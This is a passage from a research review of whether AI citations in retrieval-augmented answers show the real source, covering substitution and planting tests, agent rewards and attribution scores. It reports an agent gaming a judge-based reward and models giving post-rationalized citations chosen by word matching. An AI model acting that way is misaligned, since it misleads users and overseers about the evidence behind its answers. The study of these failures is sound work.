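In a simpler test, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, paired each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, with one false sentence, such as a wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the rise within the Qwen family continued, since the largest models would then stick to their memories most. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models, some of which reason before they answer, also followed the false document 95% to 99% of the time in the reference condition.

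Large models may still have the problem. The test used bare sentences, which lack the leftover clues found in an edited passage, and Jeripity Venkata argues that such clues explain why earlier studies disagreed so sharply about whether models follow documents. The test also didn't involve citations. But it does show that the Qwen results can't simply be extrapolated to today's commercial models.

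When Jeripity Venkata placed the model's own earlier answer in the conversation before showing it the false sentence, Claude's rate of following the sentence fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. For the best-known facts, the rates were 72% and 71%. A clinician creates a similar situation by asking the system to look up something it has already answered from memory, so whether the system answers before it searches could matter in practice.

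Instructions had the largest effect. All five models in the study gave the false answer every time when told to use only the document. When given the same sentence but told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but DeepSeek V3 still gave it 71% of the time.

Sun and colleagues found that instructions to answer only from the documents are less dependable on harder material. They used multiple-choice questions on which the model had shown a consistent belief. When GPT-5.2 was told to rely solely on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if an implausible passage contradicted its belief than if the passage agreed. When it was told to rely solely on its own knowledge, its score fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if the passage made a plausible case for another answer. An instruction to answer only from the documents makes the model rely on them more,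 sometimes almost entirely, but a developer can't assume that the model has stopped using its memory.

### Training and reasoning

Models that differ in size and family also differ in many aspects of their training. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated one of these, on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and a larger one guides it token by token. They used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions about scientific papers. For the test, they changed one fact that determined the answer, updated other mentions that depended on it, and checked that the edited paper no longer supported the old answer.

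Training raised accuracy from 49.0% to 52.4% on the original papers but lowered it from 44.5% to 39.2% on the edited ones. Of the questions the model answered correctly from the original paper, the share on which it kept that answer when given the edited paper rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. The increase was largest where the model had favored that answer before training, without seeing the paper. A developer who measured accuracy only on unedited documents would have seen an improvement and missed that the model's answers depended less on the evidence.

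The team reduced this problem by training the model on pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question, much as Longpre and colleagues had done with altered passages. The share of answers the model kept when the documents changed fell to 25.9%, and accuracy on the original papers stayed at 51.9%.

Reasoning models complicate the test because an answer can also come from the model's own earlier reasoning. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had a model reason from one version of the evidence, then substituted another version before it answered. On one set of questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in only 24% of conflicts when it continued from its stored reasoning, but in 78% when the researchers sent the same reasoning and evidence as a new request. Every model they tested this way repeated the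 outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of conflicts when it continued from its stored reasoning.

When a system keeps its reasoning between searches, an old value that still appears after the documents change does not necessarily come from the model's weights. The model may have copied it from notes it wrote while it still had the old document. Abbas and colleagues avoided this by starting each answer afresh, but an experimenter who edited only the last set of documents in a long search would wrongly attribute such answers to the model's memory.

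### Substitution in medical evidence

Apart from the drug doses in *ClashEval*, the closest medical experiment is in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research, along with the clinical trials behind them. Each question was whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with a given treatment. The researchers replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, a household object such as a toaster, or a poison.

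Nine models, the largest being Llama-3.1-405B, mostly accepted the altered trials. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, altering the treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by at most 13 percentage points on average. Larger models, reasoning models and one trained on medical text did no better. Some of the reasoning included an objection that the treatment was implausible, followed by an attempt to justify it, such as treating a SIM card as a kind of flat, absorbable material.

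These results suggest that medical evidence in the input strongly influences the answer, including when it shouldn't. They can't show how often an answer came from memory, because the researchers changed the treatment in both the question and the trials but kept the same correct choice (higher, lower or the same). A model that recognized the original trial and recalled its result would have scored the same as one that read the altered version.

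Value substitution also has a limitation for out-of-date guidance. It can attribute an answer to the document only because the model is unlikely to have learned the false value in training. A superseded dose was once official, so it may have appeared many times in the training data. If it did, the test can't show whether the answer came from the document or from training.

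## Experiments that plant words in the wrong document

Unlike value substitution, the planting test leaves the facts in the documents alone and checks whether the citation moves.

In one example, Khan and Bhuyan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarized the plot of a Batman cartoon episode that features the Joker, but it didn't mention Ledger or the film. The researchers copied four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still in the input, unchanged.

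The four words added no information that wasn't already in the Ledger article. If the original citation reflected where the answer came from, adding them should not have changed the citation.

### The first planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised the test in 2024 and extended it in the published version of their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). They had Command R+ answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset with citations, then took a cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, and appended it to a different document. They ran the model again and checked whether it cited that document for the phrase.

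| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the answer | Model cited the planted document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The percentages cover only the tests in which the old phrase reappeared. Wallat and colleagues discarded the others because a changed answer may come from a different process, which makes the citations hard to compare. Discarding them is reasonable but raises the percentages, which would be 9%, 39% and 35% if all the tests were counted.

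The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than the experiment showed. The 57% is a share of planted documents, and the model's original citations may have been good. In one case, the researchers pasted "Carl Weathers" into a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model had originally cited documents 1 and 2. After the change, it cited 1, 2 and the Nixon passage. The added citation is bad, but the test gives no reason to doubt the other two. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement on average, so citing a third here was close to its usual behavior.

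### Running the test without the planted words

A model might cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which they ran the same input without those words and subtracted the result:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the planted passage only by dropping its original citation. From the original sentence, they planted the four consecutive words with the most characters in total. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked its citation. They counted every test, including those where the planted words did not reappear.

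What the control shows depends on where the words go.

- **An uncited passage.** The control is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original input exactly, and the model always picked its most probable next token, so it reproduces its original answer. The researchers chose the passage because that answer did not cite it for the sentence in question.
- **A passage the answer cites for another sentence.** If any citation in the answer counts, the control is 100%, because the researchers chose the passage for being cited already.
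- **A passage from a different question.** Nobody could work out this control in advance, so they ran it. The model cited the out-of-place passage in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

The control makes a dramatic difference for passages that the answer already cites:

| Dataset | Cited with the planted words | Cited without them | Effect of planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58 of 69 (84%) | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |
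| QAMPARI | 97 of 123 (79%) | 123 of 123 | −21.1 points |
| HAGRID | 50 of 61 (82%) | 61 of 61 | −18.0 points |
| RAGTruth | 558 of 623 (90%) | 623 of 623 | −10.4 points |

A researcher with only the left-hand results could have reported that 79% to 90% of citations were post-rationalized. Almost any edit changes some answers, and a rate that starts at 100% can only fall, so the negative effects don't mean that planting makes citations more faithful. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only the citation on the matching sentence, planting had a positive effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

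This doesn't overturn the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same type of passage, because they also counted only citations for the planted phrase. But they had no control, so they couldn't show how much of the 55% was due to the planting.

Khan and Bhuyan's main measure is for uncited passages. On this measure, Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions (95% interval 10.4 to 17.8), 9.1% on QAMPARI (6.2 to 12.0), 14.8% on HAGRID (11.8 to 18.2) and 2.9% on RAGTruth (1.8 to 3.9). They summarize this as roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but QAMPARI also uses Wikipedia and its rate is one in eleven. RAGTruth has web passages and longer answers, and the experiment can't show which of these lowered the rate. A rate from one dataset is little help in predicting how the model will behave on another.

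Some of the moves were also milder than the Ledger example. For 186 of the 499 Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document, so even a misplaced citation would have led the reader to the right document. The sample was also selective, because the model answered "I don't know" to 30% of those questions and the researchers dropped any answer that broke the one-citation rule, which left 315.

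### Search agents rewarded for right answers

Khan and Bhuyan mainly asked whether training a model to find correct answers also improves its citations. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again if necessary. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many questions, a program compares its final answers with reference answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search all began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so Khan and Bhuyan could compare each with that original model.

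| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was detectably better than the original model on any dataset. R-Search was worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points (interval 1.2 to 4.8). It also did worse on the other three datasets, but those differences could be chance.

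The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a shift that large would halve the rate, so the study could have missed a smaller but useful improvement. The researchers also stopped the agents from searching and gave them five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The result therefore doesn't cover agents that choose their own documents. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning made R-Search worse, because the study didn't compare it with a model trained on the same data by other means.

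This reward does not depend on which document the agent cites. Suppose an agent answers "Heath Ledger" twice, citing the Ledger article once and the cartoon once. Both answers match the reference and earn the same reward, so training favors neither citation. Search-R1 may not even have produced citations to reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its output as having marked blocks for reasoning, queries, retrieved text and the final answer, but none for citations.

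Because an agent can't answer every hard question from memory, training on such questions might still teach it to read its documents more carefully. That would affect where its answers come from, but the agent could still choose citations as it did before.

### Rewards for using the evidence

Xu, Wu and colleagues developed VERITAS, a method that directly rewards an agent for using evidence. A judge model checks whether the agent's reasoning after each search draws on what the search returned. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, Search-R1 passed this check only 56% of the time. The researchers then trained a new version with an extra reward for passing, weighted at 0.05 against 1.0 for a correct answer.

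Across seven datasets, the average pass rate rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 43.1% to 44.7%. The gains in pass rate ranged from half a point on one dataset to 17 points on Natural Questions. The judge that measured the improvement had also supplied the reward, so the agent may partly have learned what the judge accepts. The signs of this were clearer when the researchers applied the extra reward from the start of training. The pass rate reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%, and they concluded that the agent had learned to game the reward. They avoided this by rewarding only correct answers at first and phasing in the extra reward later.

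VERITAS checks the agent's reasoning, not its citations. Khan and Bhuyan point out that an agent can describe its search honestly and still cite the wrong passage.

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rewarding honesty about sources. For each search query, the system also gives the model the query without documents or earlier reasoning and records what it answers from memory. The agent then sees the recalled and retrieved information separately and declares which it is using. Part of the reward depends on whether the answer matches the declared source. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, found that the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had no basis in the retrieved information in about 4% of cases, compared with 16.0% for Search-R1.

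This reward works best when the two sources give different answers. If the model learned in training that Heath Ledger played the Joker and the retrieved article also contains his name, the answer matches whichever source the agent declares, so the agent can earn the reward without identifying the one it used.

Other methods from 2026 reward citations for supporting the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) has a judge model check the agent's work against a list of criteria that includes citation support, and adds the resulting reward only if the final answer is correct. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards agents for citing documents that cover every step of the argument, and penalizes irrelevant citations so that agents can't score well by citing everything. *STAMP* (2026) uses supported citations to identify the search or page visit that first found the evidence, and credits that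 step. These rewards should make citations more useful to check, but an agent could still earn them in full by answering from memory and then finding a good supporting document.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training, penalizing the agent whenever its citation moves to the document containing the planted words. The test takes little compute and needs no judge model. But the agent might learn only to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, where Khan and Bhuyan always plant them. It would then pass the test without its citations becoming a more accurate record of what it used.

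### Could the model just be following instructions?

After planting, the cartoon summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", and the prompt includes an instruction to answer using only the passages. Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model citing the summary could therefore be following that instruction. The case for this is fairly strong here, because the summary mentions the Joker just before the planted words, and a reader could easily complete the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how many of the moved citations can be explained this way.

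Obedience is a less convincing explanation when the passage comes from a different question, because its text is unlikely to complete the claim. Planting words in such passages still had an effect of 10.8 points on Natural Questions, 4.4 on QAMPARI, 7.6 on HAGRID and 2.1 on RAGTruth. These effects are about half to three quarters as large as those for related passages, so obedience probably explains some of the moved citations but not most.

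Wallat and colleagues tested the same objection by giving Command R+ only the planted document and asking the question again. It reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had the documents it originally cited. They conclude that most of the planted documents did not contain the claim. The difference supports that conclusion, but the low figure for the original documents suggests that the check often misses real support. They also didn't run the model without documents, so it may have produced the phrase from memory in some of the 14% to 21% of cases.

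Whichever reading is right, the cartoon is a worse citation than the Ledger article, and the model chose it because of where some words appeared. But the test can't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article, written the answer, and then picked a citation by matching words. van Dort and Heuss found that they could increase or suppress citations inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with little effect on the answers, which is consistent with answering and citing being partly separate processes. "Post-rationalization" strictly means answering from memory first, so a moved citation isn't enough to justify the term.

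A citation chosen by wording could be a problem for a clinician even if the answer came from the right document. Successive editions of a guideline often share whole paragraphs. If a search returned two editions of a semaglutide guideline, a model might take its answer from the new one and cite the old one. None of these experiments used guidelines, so how often this would happen is unknown.

### Citations that stay where they are

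The other six citations in seven did not move, but that doesn't show they are faithful. A model may answer "Heath Ledger" from memory and then cite the Ledger article because it matches the answer best. That citation would be unfaithful, but four words planted in a cartoon summary may not be enough to move it. A longer or better-placed piece of text might have moved it.

A citation can also stay on the same document because of position bias. Command R+ cited the first document in its input more than twice as often as the fifth. This is partly because the search had put the most relevant documents first, but a model with a strong bias toward the first passage would tend to keep citing it when words were planted in another document, whether or not it had used that first passage.

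Because the test checks only a necessary condition for faithfulness, a citation that stays has survived a single test, and a fairly crude one.

### Why the headline rates cannot be ranked

The figures of 57%, one in seven, and 1.2% to 15.7% are shares of different things, so they are not competing estimates of how often AI citations are unfaithful.

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan | Abbas and colleagues |
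|---|---|---|---|
| **Headline rate** | 57% | About one in seven | 1.2% to 15.7% |
| **Change to the documents** | Cited phrase added to a relevant, uncited document | Four words added to an uncited passage | Number replaced throughout the passages |
| **Counted as a failure** | Model cites that document, alone or with others | Sentence's only citation moves to that passage | Model repeats the original number |
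| **Share of** | Tests where the phrase reappeared | All cited sentences tested | Claims that gave the original or the false number |
| **Models** | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B | Five sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B |

The two planting tests are the most alike, but the gap between 57% and one in seven still doesn't show that Command R+ cites less faithfully than Qwen2.5-7B. Command R+ could add the planted document to its existing citations, while Qwen had to replace one. Wallat and colleagues also excluded the tests in which the phrase disappeared.

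Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues. Two are that the tests measure different things and that the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke the behavior. Both are fair, although replacing a date with a false one is also an unusual condition. The reason they consider most important is that their first version left passage titles unedited. That explains why their early figures of 12% to 22% were too high, but not the 57%, because a planting test doesn't try to remove anything from the documents.

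Even for a single model, the two results measure different things. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number in 8.2% of decided claims under value substitution, and moved its citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions. Neither figure is the share of its everyday citations that are unfaithful.

The planting test and value substitution could rank two systems in opposite orders. A system that takes every answer from the passages but chooses its citations by matching words would often fail the planting test and never fail value substitution. A system that answers everything from memory and always cites the top-ranked passage would fail every substitution. It would pass the planting test, because planting words in an uncited passage would never change its citation.

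## Scores and internal measurements that try to identify the source

Value substitution and the planting test both need edited documents and a second answer. They can estimate how often a model's citations go wrong, but a product that warns readers about a particular sentence needs a score for that sentence. Researchers have proposed many such scores. An entailment check uses only the claim and a passage, while the other methods use the model's probabilities or the internal values it computes to produce them.

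### Deleting a passage

One way to find out whether a passage mattered is to delete it and see how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Researchers call this leave-one-out:

score of a passage = ln P(answer | all passages) − ln P(answer | all passages except this one)

Suppose a model reads five passages and answers that the first iPhone came out in 2007, giving that answer a probability of 0.90. If only passage 1 contains the date, deleting it might lower the probability to 0.30, for a score of ln 0.90 − ln 0.30 = 1.10. If passage 3 also contains the date, deleting passage 1 might lower the probability only to 0.88, for a score of 0.02. The score would be about as low if the model had memorized the date. A high score is therefore good evidence that the passage mattered, but a low score may only mean that the model could also get the answer from another passage or from memory.

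*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes many sentences at once. Each run removes each sentence with probability one half and records the probability of the original answer. The method then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which sentences were present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. The fitting pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Random deletion also works better than leave-one-out when the date appears twice, because some runs remove both copies.

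*AttriBoT* (2024) treats ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out and looks for approximations that need less compute. It found that a smaller model can replace the original, but its scores match the original's less closely.

An auditor needs a test that reveals when a model has answered from memory. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite should also do this, because it would give no part of the context any credit for such an answer.

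Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by two deletions:

- necessity = ln P(answer | all passages) − ln P(answer | all passages except the cited ones)
- sufficiency = ln P(answer | only the cited passages) − ln P(answer | all passages)

In the iPhone example, necessity is 1.10. If the model gives 2007 a probability of 0.85 when it has only the cited passage, sufficiency is ln 0.85 − ln 0.90 = −0.06, and the total is 1.04. The terms for the full set of passages cancel, so the total compares the cited passages alone with all the other passages. It does not measure what the model would have written with no passages. A model that learned the date in training might give it a probability of 0.85 with either set of passages, so its citation would score close to zero even if the model had taken the date from the cited passage.

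SelfCite used the total to choose among ten candidate citations for each statement, then trained the model to prefer the chosen ones. This raised the average citation score on a benchmark with long documents from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the documents

A different family of scores removes all the documents and asks how much less likely the answer becomes. *ConSens* (2025) does this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The score is

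ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−r)) − 1

where r is the logarithm of the perplexity without the documents divided by the perplexity with them. If the perplexity is 12 without the documents and 3 with them, r is ln 4 and the score is 0.6. If the documents make no difference, the score is 0. The calculation leaves out words that also appear in the question, since the model can predict those either way.

Even so, a sentence-level score averages over many words that have nothing to do with the disputed fact. Abbas and colleagues therefore measured the change at the disputed number alone. This invented example shows why it might help, assuming a sentence of 12 tokens in which only the probability of the year changes:

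| | P(2007) without documents | P(2007) with documents | Log change at the year | Average over the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model had not memorized the date** | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.25 |
| **Model had memorized the date** | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The two cases differ greatly at the year, but their averages over the sentence differ by about 0.2, which small changes in the other 11 tokens could easily hide.

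Abbas and colleagues tried several versions of this comparison, including the change in entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Both methods need two passes through the model, while ContextCite needs 32 to 256.

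### Tracing a word back through the model

MIRAGE, a method from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, begins with the same comparison and then looks for the responsible document. It works in three steps:

1. For each token of the answer, it measures how far the documents shifted the model's probabilities, and keeps the tokens with unusually large shifts.
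2. For each of those, it finds the token the model would have preferred without the documents. For "2007", that might be "2008".
3. It calculates gradients, which show how sensitive the model's preference for "2007" over "2008" is to each word in the documents. The documents containing the most influential words become the citations.

MIRAGE gives no citation for a token if the retrieved documents barely changed the model's prediction of it. In principle, then, it would not cite a source for a date the model had memorized well, even if a retrieved passage contained that date.

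*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARC-JSD, which deletes one sentence of the context at a time and uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities change at each token of the answer. It adds up these changes and identifies the sentence with the largest total as the source. It then makes the same comparison inside the model to find which attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) and MLP layers (which process the information at each position) respond most to losing that sentence.

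Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on influence, for example by measuring how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences. The SelfCite, MIRAGE and ARC-JSD papers mainly measured support. SelfCite's score of 79.1 comes from GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited text supported each statement. MIRAGE agreed with human annotators on up to 86.7% of answers in five languages, but the annotators had judged whether each document supported the answer, without knowing what the model used. ARC-JSD was on average about 11% more accurate than its rivals at picking the sentence the dataset's creators had marked as evidence.

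*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) requires models to cite the relevant documents even for facts they learned in training. This is sensible if the aim is to help readers check an answer, but it means a post-rationalized citation can receive a perfect score.

### Ten scores on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues tested how well ten of these scores identify a claim's origin, using the claims they had labeled by value substitution. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

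| What the score measures | Score | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change at the disputed number when the documents are removed** | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.79 | 0.67–0.90 |
| | Change in entropy | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
| **The same change over the whole sentence** | ConSens | 0.70 | 0.62–0.75 |
| | Sentence likelihood | 0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
| **Effect of deleting or isolating passages** | Sufficiency | 0.67 | 0.60–0.81 |
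| | Leave-one-out, total | 0.62 | 0.55–0.68 |
| | Leave-one-out, largest | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| | Necessity | 0.59 | 0.52–0.69 |
| **Support for the claim** | Entailment | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
| **Preference for memory or evidence** | TrustMargin | 0.46 | 0.38–0.53 |

The highest figures come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had only six claims from memory. Without that model, the average for the two best scores falls to 0.77. Measuring at the number was significantly better than measuring over the sentence on only three of the six models, so the advantage is probably real but not dependable.

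The researchers mostly wrote their own versions of the scores, but they ran ContextCite as published, on Qwen2.5-7B. Its result, which is not in the table, was 0.51 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.61), so this test did not support the claim that ContextCite gives the documents no credit when the model answers from memory. Deleting a passage removes support for both the remembered answer and the document's answer, and another passage or the model's memory may replace that support.

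The table also overstates how well the best scores would work in practice, because the researchers applied them to a number already identified as possibly coming from memory. A real detector would have to find that number first. When the researchers scored every number in the answer and took the most suspicious, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The method ranked the right number first in 51% of answers, against 26% by chance.

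### Why the best score measures knowledge

Abbas and colleagues scored the disputed number by its probability and by the entropy at that position, separately without and with the documents. On the five larger models, entropy without the documents reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83, but with the documents both measures were close to 0.5, no better than guessing.

The table for the iPhone example shows why. Without documents, the model gives 2007 a probability of 0.05 if it has not memorized the date and 0.80 if it has. Once it has a passage with the date, the probability is 0.95 either way.

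Almost all of the comparison's predictive power comes from the measurement without documents. On the five larger models, entropy without documents scores an average of 0.77, the same as the change in entropy when the documents are added. The best score in effect measures whether the model could have answered by itself.

A model that can answer from memory may still take the answer from a passage, as Qwen2.5-7B usually did in the substitution test. The score's AUROC was 0.65 for claims whose value the model could produce without documents and 0.81 for claims whose value it could not. The score was therefore less reliable when memory and the document could each have supplied the answer, which is when a reader most needs it.

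A score based on a model's internal states has the same limitation. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of nine models with and without a document. The difference indicated whether the document was likely to have been in the model's training data, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for scores based on the text's probability. However, they state that this doesn't show which source any particular answer used. The method also performed no better than chance on a benchmark with a different split of documents, so it may not work on a hospital's collection.

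### Probes that read the model while it answers

Abbas and colleagues conclude that a detector measures the wrong quantity if it reads the model's state while the documents are present. However, their evidence covers only the model's output probabilities, and they acknowledge that its hidden states (the numbers passed from layer to layer) could contain more information.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give some reason to think internal measurements can identify an answer's source. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, on examples where the answer was available only from the model's memory or only from a Wikipedia passage. If a model could name something from memory, they removed the name from the passage and asked for it. If it couldn't, they left the name in. They could therefore label the source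 of each answer without making the passage and the model's memory conflict.

On new examples of this kind, the best probes had an F1 of 0.95 to 0.96, where F1 is a measure of classification accuracy and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the text scored about 0.66, so differences in wording explain some of the probes' performance, but not most of it. The probe also worked fairly well on statements planted to contradict the model's memory, which it had not been trained on, with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In that test, it used the model's hidden states from the moment the model began its answer, with the contradictory text in its input.

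For a clinician's question, the model's memory and the document will often agree. Brink and colleagues also tested this case, and their probe attributed 87% of the answers to the document. They take this to mean that models use the document rather than memory when both are available. They may be right, but they have no labels to check this against, and the probe may partly be detecting that the answer appears in the input. When they put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, the probe's score dropped to 0.72. The probe is more promising than the output scores, but nobody has yet shown that it can identify the source when memory and document agree.

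### Why the entailment checks failed

Abbas and colleagues attribute the entailment checks' score of 0.51 to the structure of the problem, since a citation picked to match a remembered answer will pass the check. They repeated the test with three more entailment models, and the average across all four was 0.53.

The argument makes sense for ordinary documents, but the experiment does not test it. The software had removed the original number from every passage, so a model that answered from memory had no passage to cite that agreed with its answer. When Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage, that passage contained the claimed number for 0 of 35 claims from memory and 96.5% of claims from the documents. A good entailment checker should have separated the two groups easily, since simply searching the cited passage for the number would have given an AUROC of about 0.98.

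The checker instead reached 0.53 on these claims, and gave the contradicted ones a higher average support score (0.33) than the others (0.21). It looks like a weak verifier, since it seems to have detected that the claim and the passage were about the same subject but not that their dates differed.

Qi and colleagues also describe entailment models as brittle and prone to shortcuts. The 11-billion-parameter checker they used as a baseline agreed with human judgments on 83% of Bengali examples when they were translated into English, but only 34% when they were not. Buchmann and Gurevych note that automatic citation evaluators' accuracy can fall to around 50% on complex cases. The four checkers in the AUROC test all had well under a billion parameters, so a stronger one might have caught the changed dates.

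A stronger checker would still not show whether the answer came from the passage, because in ordinary use the passage contains the correct date. But the failure matters for the checkers' intended job, because one that misses a wrong year might also miss a wrong dose and approve a citation that contradicts the answer.

### When a warning is worth showing

A weak detector can still be useful if missed cases are costly. Let c be the cost of missing a claim from memory, relative to the cost of a false warning. If a fraction p of the warnings are right, each warning saves p × c on average and costs 1 − p. Warnings therefore pay when

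p > 1 / (1 + c)

The fraction p is the detector's precision. The best precision that Abbas and colleagues found on any model was 45%, for Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, 100 warnings would have these results:

| Cost of a miss (c) | Precision needed | Net benefit of 100 warnings at 45% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −10 |
| 3 | 25% | +80 |
| 5 | 17% | +170 |

With equal penalties, warnings did not reduce the total penalty on any of the six models. With c = 3, they reduced it by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B, 7% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but did not reduce it on the other three. The largest reduction was 46%, on Qwen2.5-14B with c = 5, but it required warnings on 35% of claims.

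Treating the two errors as equally bad is a harsh assumption, as Abbas and colleagues recognize. A false warning makes someone check a sound citation, while a miss leaves a false impression of where the claim came from. In medicine, c could well be above 3. But a high enough c makes the detector unnecessary. About 8% of the claims from Qwen2.5-7B came from memory, so if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false warning, it is worth checking every citation.

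### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss approached the problem from the other end, by looking for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which values change its behavior.

In one run, the model received the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a document that answered it. In the other, the document stated a similar fact about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the answer, the researchers compared how strongly the model favored an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, over a full stop. They then copied values between the runs and calculated

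score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and 1 after copying a value into the irrelevant run, the score is 3/6. That one value has restored half of the citing behavior.

van Dort and Heuss found that matching names played a large part. An early layer marks "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries this mark to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet changing the internal values at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. Attention heads and MLP layers in the middle of the network then add to the signal, and later layers turn it into a citation. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but no single head could restore more than about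 30%. Several conditions apparently have to hold before the model cites.

They call name matching a shallow heuristic, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The irrelevant document stated the same kind of fact about a different subject, so the name was the main clue to relevance, and a careful human reader would have used it too. A better test would include a document that names Uganda without mentioning its capital, because citing that document for "Kampala" would be evidence of a shallow heuristic.

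The evidence that citing is separate from using the document is also mixed. Van Dort and Heuss expected that if the two were closely linked, the model's internal representation of the answer would be one of the strongest influences on the citation, and it was not. But they also found that the signals came together at the answer, and they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not check how much the two processes overlap.

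### Turning citations up and down

The researchers then strengthened or weakened the components they had found:

- **Missing citations.** Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations on single-fact questions, with almost no effect on the answers.
- **Unwarranted citations.** Weakening them by 40% removed 9 of 13, at a small cost in accuracy.
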